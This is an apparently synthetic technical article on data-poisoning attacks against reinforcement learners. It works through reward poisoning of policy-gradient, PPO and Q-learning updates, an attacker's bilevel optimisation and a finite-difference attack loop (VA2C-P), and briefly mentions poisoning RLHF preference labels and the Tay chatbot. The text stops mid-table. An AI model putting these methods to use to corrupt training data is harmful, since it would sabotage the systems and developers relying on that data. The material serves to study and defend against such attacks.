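# Data poisoning of reinforcement learners whose updates cannot be differentiated directly

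## How a reinforcement learner updates its policy and how poisoning enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and adjusts its behaviour to improve its scores. In a data poisoning attack, someone alters parts of the program's training experience so that it learns to behave badly or in a specific way the attacker has chosen. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) cites the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that adapted to its conversations. A group of Twitter users coordinated to steer it into producing racist output.

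The *learner* is the program under attack together with its training algorithm, and the *attacker* is whoever alters its data. To choose changes to the data well, the attacker has to predict how each one will affect the learner's trained behaviour. For some learning algorithms, a formula gives this effect. Others, including some of the most popular, compute their new behaviour by picking the best of many candidates or by running a long optimisation. No convenient formula exists for these, so attackers have had to approximate the effect or do without predicting it.

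### States, rewards and values

At each step the learner is in a *state* $s$, takes an *action* $a$ and receives a *reward* $r$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$. The record $(s, a, r, s')$ is a *transition*. The environment's *dynamics* are the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. A *policy* $\pi$ is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may be random, in which case $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. The usual model of this process is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

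The learner's aim is a high *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to a learner that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17.

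Two functions summarise how good a policy is. The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the learner follows $\pi$. The *Q function* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when it takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Their difference, $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, is the *advantage* of the action, meaning how much better it is than what the policy does on average. For the best possible policy the Q function satisfies the Bellman optimality equation,

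$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, use an environment small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Staying gives a reward of 1, moving gives 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A learner that always stays collects $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$, so staying has a Q value of 10. Moving once and then always staying collects $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so moving has a Q value of 9. The best policy is therefore to stay in both states. An untrained learner that chooses between the actions with equal probability has a value of only 5 in either state. Under that policy, staying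 has an advantage of $+0.5$ and moving $-0.5$.

### Three kinds of update

An *update* is one step of training. It takes the current policy and a batch of data and produces the next policy.

The simplest update is the *vanilla policy gradient*. The policy has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the learner takes one small step in the direction that should raise its return. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, estimate that direction with an average over the $N$ transitions in the batch:

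$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

The gradient term points towards parameters that make action $a_i$ more likely. The estimated advantage $\hat A_i$ scales this term and reverses its direction if the action turned out worse than average. The new parameters are $\theta + \alpha \hat g$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose the two-state learner has one parameter and stays with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so that $\theta = 0$ is the coin toss. On a batch that contains each of the four possible transitions once, and with the true advantages, $\hat g$ is 0.25. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of staying rises from 0.50 to 0.56. If an attacker swaps the rewards of the two actions, the probability falls to 0.44. Because $\hat g$ is a quarter of the difference between the two rewards, intermediate rewards give probabilities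 between these two values.

One step per batch wastes experience, which is often expensive to gather. Taking many steps on the same batch is the obvious remedy, but Schulman and colleagues found that with the plain objective it often changes the policy destructively. Their *proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, limits the damage. It tracks the ratio $\rho_i(\theta)$ between the new and the old probability of each action in the batch and maximises

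$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\!\big(\rho_i(\theta)\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i(\theta),\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,\hat A_i\big).$$

The clip holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, so raising a good action's probability by more than a fifth in one update brings no further gain. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82. Without the clip or any other penalty, the same objective averaged $-0.39$. That average was negative because the learner ended up worse than random on one task.

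In the two-state example, PPO raises the probability of staying until it reaches 0.6. At that point the ratio is 1.2 for staying and 0.8 for moving, and the objective becomes flat. With enough small steps, PPO reaches 0.6 whether the advantage is large or tiny, so the updated policy no longer varies smoothly with the reward.

In a single PPO update, as set out in the pseudocode of *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), the learner collects a batch, shuffles it, splits it into minibatches and computes the loss on each in turn. It then reshuffles the batch and repeats this for a set number of passes. The loss also includes an error term for the learned value function and a bonus for keeping the policy random. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) treats each iteration as data collection followed by an inner optimisation loop. An attacker who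 wants to predict the effect of one altered reward has to follow it through that whole loop.

*Q-learning* works differently. The learner keeps an estimate of $Q$ and corrects it after every transition:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random actions to explore. The operation that returns the highest-scoring option is the *argmax*. Starting from zero with $\alpha = 1$, a two-state learner that repeatedly stays in A revises its estimate for staying to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, approaching 10. A *planning* learner instead derives its policy from a model of the environment. The one that Ma and colleagues study builds this model by counting how often each next state followed each action and averaging the observed rewards, then solves for the best policy in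 the model.

In both cases, the argmax makes the policy change in jumps as the data changes. If the reward for staying drops from 1 to 0.95, the Q values fall to 9.5 and 8.55. Staying remains the action with the higher value, so the policy does not change, and its derivative with respect to the reward is zero.

### Gathering data and receiving it

Learners also differ in where their data come from. In *online* training, the learner runs its current policy $\pi_k$, records the resulting states, actions and rewards as a batch $O_k$, updates to $\pi_{k+1}$, and runs the new policy to get the next batch. Policy gradient methods and PPO are mostly *on-policy*, meaning they learn only from data the current policy has just produced. Q-learning is *off-policy*, so it can also learn from old batches or from logs of some other system.

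That flexibility allows training on a fixed dataset with no further contact with the environment, which is called *offline* or *batch* reinforcement learning. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the resulting supply chain, in which anyone may publish experience data, developers train on it to save money, and a malicious provider needs only to get a few altered records into the collection.

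### What an attacker can change, and why

Poisoning happens during training and changes the policy itself, whereas *evasion* fools a finished policy. Ma and colleagues illustrate evasion with the video game Pong. An attacker alters some pixels on the screen, and the program misreads the position and moves down when it should move up, but its policy does not change. A poisoned learner misbehaves even when the screen has not been altered. Data poisoning also differs from *model poisoning*, which *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) defines as tampering with the learned parameters directly. A data poisoner alters only the data stream, and the learning algorithm then changes the parameters.

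Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) give the most detailed account of the options in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*. Their main example is a recommender system, where the state is a user, the action is a recommended item and the reward is a click. An attacker can poison the rewards by blocking or faking clicks, the states by raising a teenager's recorded age, and the actions by adding a fake item to the list of past recommendations. An attacker with more reach can change the environment, as when a seller alters prices to change how customers behave, or can interfere with the execution of actions, as when a nudge to a steering wheel turns a car 100 degrees instead of 90. Sun and colleagues regard changing the environment as the most powerful of these attacks and the hardest to defend against. Falsified action records are easy for a learner to detect because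 it can check them against the actions it took.

Most work has focused on poisoning rewards. Li and colleagues suggest one reason is that people usually design rewards by hand, and small changes to them attract little notice. Their own attacker sits between the environment and the learner and changes both the reward and the next state, using only next states that could really have followed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is used to train language models, people's choices between pairs of answers replace the hand-written reward. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies attacks on those preference labels.

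The attacker may want either to ruin the learner or to make it adopt a *target policy* $\pi^\dagger$. Both aims can be expressed as an *attacker's loss* $L_A$, which the attacker tries to minimize. If the aim is ruin, $L_A$ is the learner's expected return. If the aim is a target policy, $L_A$ is the distance between the learned policy and $\pi^\dagger$. Sun and colleagues consider ruin the harder goal for an attacker that starts without knowing the environment, because it must first learn what the worst behaviour is and then lead the learner there. A similar pair of aims appears in settings without rewards. Kalra et al. (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, poison recorded demonstrations that a program learns to copy, and they describe earlier poisoning of supervised learners as aiming either to degrade performance or to implant a behaviour that appears at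 test time.

The attacker faces two limits. *Attack power*, $\epsilon$, caps the total change within one update. For rewards, Sun and colleagues measure it as the root-mean-square change per reward. For discrete actions, they give the example of a power of 0.1, which lets the attacker flip up to a tenth of the actions. *Attack budget*, $C$, caps the number of updates the attacker may poison. With a fixed dataset, the corresponding limits are the share of records altered and the size of each alteration.

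Attackers also differ in what they know, though papers use the terms for this differently. Sun and colleagues use *white-box* and *black-box* to describe what the attacker knows about the learner, and neither of their attackers knows the environment's dynamics. Li and colleagues use *black-box* to describe what the attacker knows about the environment, and their attacker also does not need to know which algorithm the learner runs.

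| Attacker | Environment's dynamics | Learner's algorithm | Learner's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | known | known | known |
| White-box, Sun and colleagues | unknown | known | known |
| Black-box, Sun and colleagues | unknown | known | unknown |
| Black-box, Li and colleagues | unknown, except which next states are possible | not needed | not needed |

### The attacker's problem in symbols

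Put together, these pieces form a *bilevel problem*, an optimisation problem that contains the solution of another. Let $D_k$ be the part of the batch that the attacker can alter in update $k$, and let a check mark denote anything poisoned. The version that Sun and colleagues try to solve in practice is

$$\min_{\check D_k}\ L_A(\check\pi_{k+1}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \check\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\, J(\pi, \pi_k, \check O_k), \qquad U(D_k, \check D_k) \le \epsilon .$$

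Among all alterations of this batch whose size $U$ stays within the attacker's power, the attacker seeks the one that benefits it most once the learner has trained on the batch. The inner line is the learner's update, which selects the policy that scores best on the learner's objective $J$, given its current policy and the poisoned batch $\check O_k$. This update does not account for the tampering. Real algorithms such as PPO only approximate the argmax.

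Ma and colleagues reverse the problem for a fixed dataset. They require the attack to succeed and minimise the change, looking for the rewards closest to the originals that make the target policy the learner's only optimal policy. In the two-state example, their target is to move in every state, and they require moving to beat staying by at least 1. The gap between the two rewards must therefore go from 1 in favour of staying to 1 in favour of moving. The smallest change that achieves this splits the difference evenly, so that the reward is 0 for staying and 1 for moving. The Q values swap, becoming 10 for moving and 9 for staying. All four rewards in the dataset have changed by 1, so the Euclidean distance from the original rewards is $\sqrt{4} = 2$.

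### Why online learners are harder to poison

The bilevel problem for a single update is a simplification, because an attacker cares about the policy at the end of training, or the whole run of policies along the way. The full problem therefore adds up the attacker's losses over all remaining updates and lets the attacker poison at most $C$ of them. Sun and colleagues judge this version impractical to solve directly. Choosing which updates to poison is a combinatorial problem of a kind that is NP-hard in general, and the answer depends on later batches that do not exist yet.

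An online reinforcement learner produces its own training data. Batch $k+1$ comes from policy $\pi_{k+1}$, which already reflects whatever the attacker did to batch $k$. The attacker therefore cannot see all the data before training begins, as someone poisoning a supervised learner such as an image classifier usually can. Even when a classifier learns from a stream, its mistakes do not change which images arrive next. An attacker can avoid needing future data by planning for one update at a time. The resulting plan always satisfies the constraints of the full problem, but it can be far from optimal.

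Poisoning can even backfire, because the samples depend on one another. Sun and colleagues sketch a case in which an attacker sees that action $a_1$ earns less reward than $a_0$ in the current state and steers the learner into $a_1$. A few steps later, that path reaches a state with a much higher reward than anything on the other branch, so the attack has helped the learner. When they altered rewards in random directions as a baseline for their own attack, VA2C-P, the learner in some runs did better than with clean data. The same dependence also means that a well-chosen change can do more harm than it would to a classifier, since one bad decision changes all the data the learner collects afterwards.

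An attacker that knew the environment's dynamics could simulate the future and check for such surprises, and much of the earlier work assumed this knowledge. But it is hard to get outside toy problems, and estimating the dynamics by experiment may be too expensive, as in financial market making, where every trial is a real trade. The attacker in Sun and colleagues' work therefore learns only by eavesdropping on the learner's experience.

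A fixed dataset is much easier to poison. All the data exist before training starts, and Ma and colleagues' attacker can compute the same estimate of the dynamics as the learner, from the same records. Steps still depend on one another, because changing one reward shifts the Q values of every state from which the best policy leads to that reward, but the attacker can use the estimated dynamics to calculate those shifts in advance.

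## When the effect of a poisoned reward can be differentiated

An attacker who can nudge rewards wants to know how much a small change to each one would lower the attacker's loss. If the learner takes one smooth step per batch, the chain rule gives the answer. Let $\theta$ be the parameters before the update, $\theta'$ the parameters after it, and $\check r_j$ the poisoned value of the $j$-th reward. Then

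$$\frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \check r_j} = \nabla_{\theta'} L_A \cdot \frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \check r_j}.$$

The first factor is how the new parameters affect the attacker's loss. The second is how the reward affects the new parameters, and this factor causes the difficulty with PPO and Q-learning.

### The formula for vanilla policy gradient

Vanilla policy gradient adds $\alpha \hat g$ to its parameters, where $\hat g$ is an average over the $N$ transitions in the batch. Statisticians call its gradient term, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the *score* of the action. A reward enters the update only through the advantage estimates. The simplest estimate is the *reward-to-go*, the discounted sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode:

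$$\hat A_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The reward at step $j$ therefore counts towards the action at step $j$ and every earlier action in the same episode, with weight $\gamma^{j-t}$. Differentiating the update gives

$$\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \check r_j} = \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{j} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Raising a reward makes the learner more likely to repeat the action that earned it and, to a lesser degree, the actions that led up to it. The effect grows with the step size and shrinks with the batch size. Because the update is linear in the rewards, the derivative gives the exact change in the update for a reward change of any size.

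In practice, learners usually subtract an estimate of the state's value from the reward-to-go. This doesn't change the derivative if the learner fitted the estimate before it received the batch. The advantage formula that Schulman and colleagues use with PPO has a second decay parameter, $\lambda$, and replaces $\gamma$ in the sum with $\gamma\lambda$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward counts toward an action 20 steps earlier with weight 0.82. Adding $\lambda = 0.95$ reduces that weight to 0.29.

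The same derivative can be used to help a learner. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) trained a module that adds its own rewards to a game's score, and used the chain rule to adjust those rewards so that the updated policy would earn more of the real score. Learners with the added rewards did better in most test environments. An attacker who wants the learner to do badly follows the same gradient in the opposite direction.

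The first factor is easy to compute when the attacker has a target policy, because the distance to the target depends directly on $\theta'$. It is harder to compute when the attacker wants to ruin the learner, because the attacker's loss is then the return of the updated policy, but the recorded batch came from the old one. Zheng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both correct for this with *importance sampling*, which weights each recorded action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This factor must use the true rewards, since the attacker wants to lower the learner's true return.

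In their Equation 12, Sun and colleagues multiply these ratios over a whole trajectory. If each ratio were 1.12, a trajectory of 100 steps would get a weight above 80,000, so a few trajectories could dominate the estimate. Their pseudocode uses the ratio for a single step, which keeps the weights moderate but doesn't account for the change in which states the new policy visits.

### A two-step example

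In the environment with states A and B, staying gives a reward of 1, moving gives 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose the learner has one parameter per state, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, both starting at 0, and stays with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives the score for this kind of policy. Here it is 1 if the learner stays or 0 if it moves, minus the current probability of staying. That probability starts at 0.5, so staying has a score of $+0.5$ and moving has a score of $-0.5$.

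The learner starts in A, moves to B for a reward of 0, and stays there for a reward of 1. These two transitions are the whole batch, so $N = 2$. The rewards-to-go are 0.9 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the clean update sets $\theta_A$ to $-0.225$ and $\theta_B$ to $0.25$, which gives staying probabilities of 0.444 in A and 0.562 in B.

Suppose the attacker wants the learner to move in both states and takes the sum of the two staying probabilities as the loss. After the clean update the loss is 1.0062. Raising a reward by one unit would have these effects, with the last column exact only for small changes:

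| Reward | Effect on $\theta_A$ | Effect on $\theta_B$ | Effect on attacker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (moving in A) | $-0.25$ | 0 | $-0.062$ |
| Second (staying in B) | $-0.225$ | $+0.25$ | $+0.006$ |

Raising the second reward has little effect on the loss because it encourages both staying in B and the move that led there, and these effects nearly cancel. The attacker should therefore concentrate on the first reward. Raising it by 0.1 brings the loss to 1.0000, almost exactly as the derivative predicts.

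Sun and colleagues limit attack power with projected gradient descent, in which the attacker steps down the gradient and scales the change back whenever it exceeds the limit. With a power of 0.1, measured as the root-mean-square change per reward, the attacker here raises the first reward by 0.141 and lowers the second by 0.014, which reduces the loss to 0.9974.

### A mismatch in the published equations

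Sun and colleagues give their own version of this derivation in equations 11 to 13, but the three equations describe different learners. Equation 11, the update, multiplies the sum of all the scores in a trajectory by the trajectory's total undiscounted reward. Differentiating it would give every reward the same influence on every action, including actions taken after the reward arrived. Equation 12, for the first factor, uses the total reward discounted from the start of the trajectory. Equation 13, the derivative, uses the discounted reward-to-go and matches the sum derived above, except that it lacks the factor $\alpha/N$.

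Leaving out the learner's step size and batch size does not change the direction of the attack, because these constants scale all the derivatives equally. The attacker can compensate by adjusting its own step size. But it needs the constants to predict how far the policy will move. If the learner's step size is 0.001, leaving them out overstates the effect at least a thousandfold.

Mixing total reward with reward-to-go changes the direction. If the learner in the example updated by equation 11, both rewards would push $\theta_A$ down and $\theta_B$ up by equal amounts. The two staying probabilities would then always add to 1, and changing either reward could not affect the attacker's loss. An attacker relying on equation 13 would still use its power on the first reward.

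Without discounting, the two kinds of update agree on average over many batches, because an action cannot influence rewards that came before it, but they can differ greatly on the single recorded batch the attacker has to poison. The mismatch may not have affected the experiments, since Sun and colleagues' pseudocode re-runs the learner's actual update instead of using equation 13.

### Greedy choices between actions

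The formula relies on a policy whose action probabilities change gradually, which a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value does not have. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues pointed out that an arbitrarily small change in an action's estimated value can decide whether such a learner selects it. They contrasted this with policy gradient methods, where small parameter changes cause only small changes in the policy.

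Suppose a learner has one state and two actions, with true rewards of 1.0 and 0.8. It records one reward for each action, then always takes the action with the higher recorded reward. The attacker can alter only the reported reward for the second action, and the attacker's loss is the true reward the learner earns afterward.

| Reported reward for second action | Learner's choice | True reward earned | Derivative of attacker's loss |
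|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | first | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | first | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | first | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | tie | depends on the tie-break | undefined |
| 1.01 | second | 0.8 | 0 |

Changing the reported reward has no effect until it passes 1.0, at which point the learner loses a fifth of its reward at once. The derivative at 0.80 is therefore zero, and an attacker who starts there and follows it never changes the reward. The derivative also doesn't distinguish an attacker who may change the reward by only 0.15, and must fail, from one who may change it by 0.25 and could succeed.

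*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that the argmax is piecewise constant, so its derivatives are zero almost everywhere and undefined at ties. Calling such a function "non-differentiable" is therefore slightly misleading, as *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (2019) points out for algorithms that pick the best of a finite set of solutions. Their gradient exists almost everywhere, but it is zero wherever it exists, so it gives an optimiser no direction for an update.

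The derivative can be zero even when an attack is making progress over several updates. Suppose a learner estimates the values of two actions at 1.0 and 0.8, chooses the action with the higher estimate, and moves an estimate halfway towards each new reward. The attacker reports a reward of 1.1 for the second action twice. The first report raises its estimate to 0.95, which leaves the choice unchanged, and the second raises it to 1.025, which changes the choice. An attacker who judged each update by the resulting policy would see no benefit in the first report, although the attack needed it. The estimates change smoothly with the rewards, and this information is lost only when the learner chooses an action. An attacker can recover some of it by using the gap between the estimates, or by replacing the hard choice with a smooth *softmax*, which gives higher-valued actions higher probability.

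### Argmax over parameters

"Argmax" also appears in descriptions of PPO, but there, as in the bilevel problem, it ranges over continuous parameters, and its output may vary smoothly. For example, if a learner picks the $\theta$ that maximises $r\theta - \theta^2/2$, then $\theta = r$, and its derivative with respect to the reward $r$ is 1.

*Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) states the general condition for differentiability. If the objective is strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, and the allowed region is convex, the maximiser is unique, changes continuously and has a derivative almost everywhere.

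Limits on the parameters can still make the derivative zero. If $\theta$ must lie between 0 and 1 and the reward is 1.5, the maximiser is 1 and stays there when the reward changes slightly. *$\lambda_S$* (2020), a paper on programming languages with built-in differentiation, covers maximisers inside the allowed range and at its edge. A maximiser inside the range satisfies an equation that sets the slope of the objective to zero. If a nonzero slope holds the maximiser at the edge, its derivative is zero.

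A neural network usually has no closed-form solution to differentiate. The objective is also not concave in the network's weights, so it can have several peaks, and a small change in one reward may make a different peak the highest. Near a single well-behaved peak, however, the derivative can exist even without a closed-form solution.

### Discrete changes and hidden learners

Sometimes the learner's update is differentiable, but the attacker can only make discrete changes to the data. In CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, each action is 0 or 1, so an attacker who alters a recorded action can only flip it. Preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback have the same limitation. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, which the attacker cannot make in these cases.

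The attacker can still compute the effect of a particular flip. In the two-step example, relabelling the move in A as a stay reverses the sign of its score. The updated $\theta_A$ becomes $+0.225$ instead of $-0.225$, and the probability of staying in A rises from 0.44 to 0.56. Choosing among combinations of flips is difficult because a batch of 100 actions offers about 17 trillion ways to flip exactly ten. The search is easier for a single vanilla policy gradient step with fixed advantage estimates, because the effects of separate flips on the parameters are additive, but they are no longer additive after many training steps.

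Recorded states are more convenient when they are continuous, because the score of the action taken in a state can then be differentiated with respect to that state if the policy network is smooth. Sun and colleagues used networks with the smooth tanh activation function in their experiments.

In other cases the derivative exists but the attacker cannot compute it. The formula contains the scores of the learner's actions, which depend on the learner's current parameters. If the learner in the example stayed in A with probability 0.9, the score for moving would be $-0.9$ instead of $-0.5$. An attacker who assumed 0.5 would get the right sign but underestimate the effect by almost half.

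The black-box attacker of Sun and colleagues trains an *imitating policy* by running the learner's algorithm on the same observations, including any that the attacker has poisoned. It then computes its attack against this policy. In their experiments the attack still worked, though less well than one computed from the learner's real parameters.

### What PPO actually computes

Sun and colleagues describe PPO's update rule as an argmax and call an analytic derivative "challenging". But PPO as implemented only approximates that argmax by taking a fixed number of gradient steps.

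The exact argmax would describe the learner poorly in any case. In the earlier two-state example with a single parameter, every policy that stays with probability 0.6 or more maximises the clipped objective, so the policy the learner ends up with depends on the steps it takes during optimisation.

The effect of a poisoned reward along that route can be differentiated. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at the old policy, where the probability ratio is 1. The policy part of PPO's first step is therefore a vanilla policy gradient step, and the formula above applies to it. The calculation gets longer from the second step on, because the learner evaluates its gradient at parameters that already depend on the poisoned reward. Differentiating through the whole sequence, known as *unrolling*, is possible as long as each step is differentiable.

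The clip causes an exception, because it can make the final policy jump when the reward changes slightly. Suppose the two-state learner trains on one transition in which it stayed, and takes two gradient steps with $\alpha = 1$. If the estimated advantage is 0.81, the first step raises the probability of staying to just under 0.6, where the clip does not apply, and the second step raises it to 0.69. If the advantage is 0.82, the first step takes the probability past 0.6, the gradient drops to zero and the learner stops at 0.60. The slightly higher reward therefore leaves the rewarded action less likely than the lower one does. The final policy has an ordinary nonzero derivative on either side of the threshold, which is near 0.811, but that derivative does not reveal the jump. Smaller steps make the jump smaller.

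*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) differentiates through PPO to trace the influence of individual training records. It avoids this problem by using a variant of PPO that replaces the clip with a smooth penalty on the distance between the old and new policies. This changes the learner somewhat. In the robot tests of Schulman and colleagues, the best fixed penalty had an average score of 0.72, compared with 0.82 for the clip.

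Liu and colleagues then compared their predictions with what happened when they removed groups of records and retrained for two rounds. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22 on the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, respectively. For a simpler method that ignores how later steps transform a change, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.14. The derivative through PPO thus carries information about the effect of data, but it is a weak predictor even for a smoothed learner.

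"Non-differentiable" has yet another meaning in work on online learners. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the collection of new data non-differentiable, because a small change in the policy either changes the action taken at some step or does not. They therefore limited their analysis to one round of PPO, in which the data are fixed. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by differentiating the probabilities of the possible data instead of the data themselves. Including the resulting term barely changed their correlations over the two rounds.

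Calling PPO's update "non-differentiable" usually means that there is no convenient formula for its derivative. In their analysis of when attacking one update at a time is optimal, Sun and colleagues assume that the learner's update is differentiable with respect to the poisoned rewards. To attack PPO in practice, they change a reward slightly, run the update again and measure the difference.

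## Estimating the gradient by re-running the update

An attacker with no formula for the derivative of an update can measure it instead. The attacker keeps a copy of the learner, trains the copy on the recorded batch, then changes one reward slightly, trains again from the same starting point and compares the results. Write $f(\theta, \check r)$ for the parameters that the learner's algorithm produces from parameters $\theta$ and poisoned rewards $\check r$. The estimate for the $j$-th reward is

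$$\frac{\partial L_A}{\partial \check r_j} \approx \frac{L_A\big(f(\theta, \check r + \Delta e_j)\big) - L_A\big(f(\theta, \check r)\big)}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the size of the change and $e_j$ is a vector with 1 in position $j$ and 0 everywhere else. An estimate of this kind is a *finite difference*. The attacker only has to be able to run $f$, which may contain a clip, an argmax or thousands of optimisation steps. Those features don't stop the procedure, but they affect how good the estimate is.

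### A method from image classification

Sun and colleagues took the idea from *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which uses it to poison image classifiers and calls it the *direct gradient method*. The attacker gives a trained network an extra image with a false label, and the network takes a gradient step on it and becomes worse at recognising ordinary images. The attacker knows the network's weights and wants to find the pixel values that do the most damage.

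The network's new weights depend on the poisoned image through the gradient of the training loss, so their derivative with respect to the pixels is a matrix of second derivatives, $-\alpha\, \partial^2 L_p / \partial w\, \partial x_p$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $L_p$ is the loss on the poisoned image $x_p$, and $w$ is the weights. Yang and colleagues judged this matrix difficult to compute, either from an explicit formula or by a method like backpropagation. The difficulty was smaller than they thought, because automatic differentiation software can multiply the matrix by a vector in a few times the time it takes to compute an ordinary gradient.

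To get around this, they added a small amount to one pixel, retrained the network, measured the loss on a group of ordinary images, and divided the change in loss by the amount added. After doing this for every pixel, they changed each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increased the loss, and repeated the process until the loss settled. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 96.82% to as low as 8.84%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 71.20% to 20.51%.

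This method is slow because each pixel value needs its own retraining, and an MNIST image has 784 values and a CIFAR-10 image 3,072. With 1,000 ordinary images in the group, one poisoned CIFAR-10 image took 3,448 seconds. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained a second network to generate poisoned images, which needed only one update of the target network per round. This took 14.4 seconds, 239 times faster, and did nearly as much damage. The generator saved much less time on MNIST with a group of 10 images, where the two methods took 3.84 and 4.18 seconds, and its images did less harm. Yang and colleagues also describe a detector that checks for training data with unusually high loss.

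### The inner loop of VA2C-P

VA2C-P stands for Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison. Sun and colleagues built it on the direct gradient method and left the generator aside. An attacker who knows the learner's parameters and wants to ruin it by altering rewards does the following with each batch:

1. Copy the learner's parameters, run its update on the clean batch and record the attacker's loss.
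2. Add $\Delta$ to one reward, rerun the update from the same starting parameters, and divide the change in the loss by $\Delta$. Undo the change and do the same for every other reward in the batch.
3. Move all the rewards at once against the estimated gradient, by $\beta$ times its length.
4. If the root-mean-square change now exceeds the attack power $\epsilon$, shrink it back to that limit. This is the projection.
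5. Rerun the update with the new rewards to get the new loss, and return to step 2 until the loss stops changing or the attacker reaches a set number of rounds.

In the published pseudocode, the attacker reruns step 5 with the probed rewards from step 2. This must be a misprint, because the loss would then correspond to the wrong rewards.

In the two-step example from the previous section, where a formula exists, the loop gives the same attack as the formula. The learner moved from A to B for a reward of 0 and stayed in B for a reward of 1, and the attacker's loss after the clean update was 1.0062. With $\Delta = 0.1$, probing the first reward lowers the loss to 1.0000, which gives an estimate of $-0.062$. Probing the second reward gives an estimate of $+0.006$. If $\beta = 10$, the attacker would raise the first reward by 0.62 and lower the second by 0.06, far beyond an attack power of 0.1.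 The projection shrinks these changes to 0.141 and 0.014, so the attacker arrives at the same attack as before without using the score of any action.

That took two probes because the batch held two rewards. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the A2C and ACKTR learners update on batches of 80 transitions, so each gradient step needs 80 imitated updates, plus one more to evaluate the result. Ten gradient steps would need 810. The attacker must also do this work for batches it leaves unpoisoned, since it decides whether to poison a batch only after computing the attack. These learners train for 80,000 transitions, or 1,000 real updates, so even with one gradient step per batch, the probes would add up to 80,000 imitated updates over a full run.

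PPO requires more computation. In these experiments it updates after every episode, so a 1,000-step episode requires 1,000 probes, and each probe repeats PPO's many passes over the batch. The probes are independent, so an attacker with enough processors can run them in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

### Choosing the step size

A smaller $\Delta$ gives a better estimate for a smooth learner, until rounding errors dominate. If the learner jumps, the estimate depends heavily on $\Delta$ and may not settle at any useful value. For example, the earlier learner chooses whichever of its two actions has the higher recorded reward. The true rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, and the attacker can alter only the report for the second action.

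| Reported reward before probe | Step $\Delta$ | Reported reward after probe | Change in attacker's loss | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.05 | $-0.2$ | $-0.8$ |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.01 | $-0.2$ | $-10$ |

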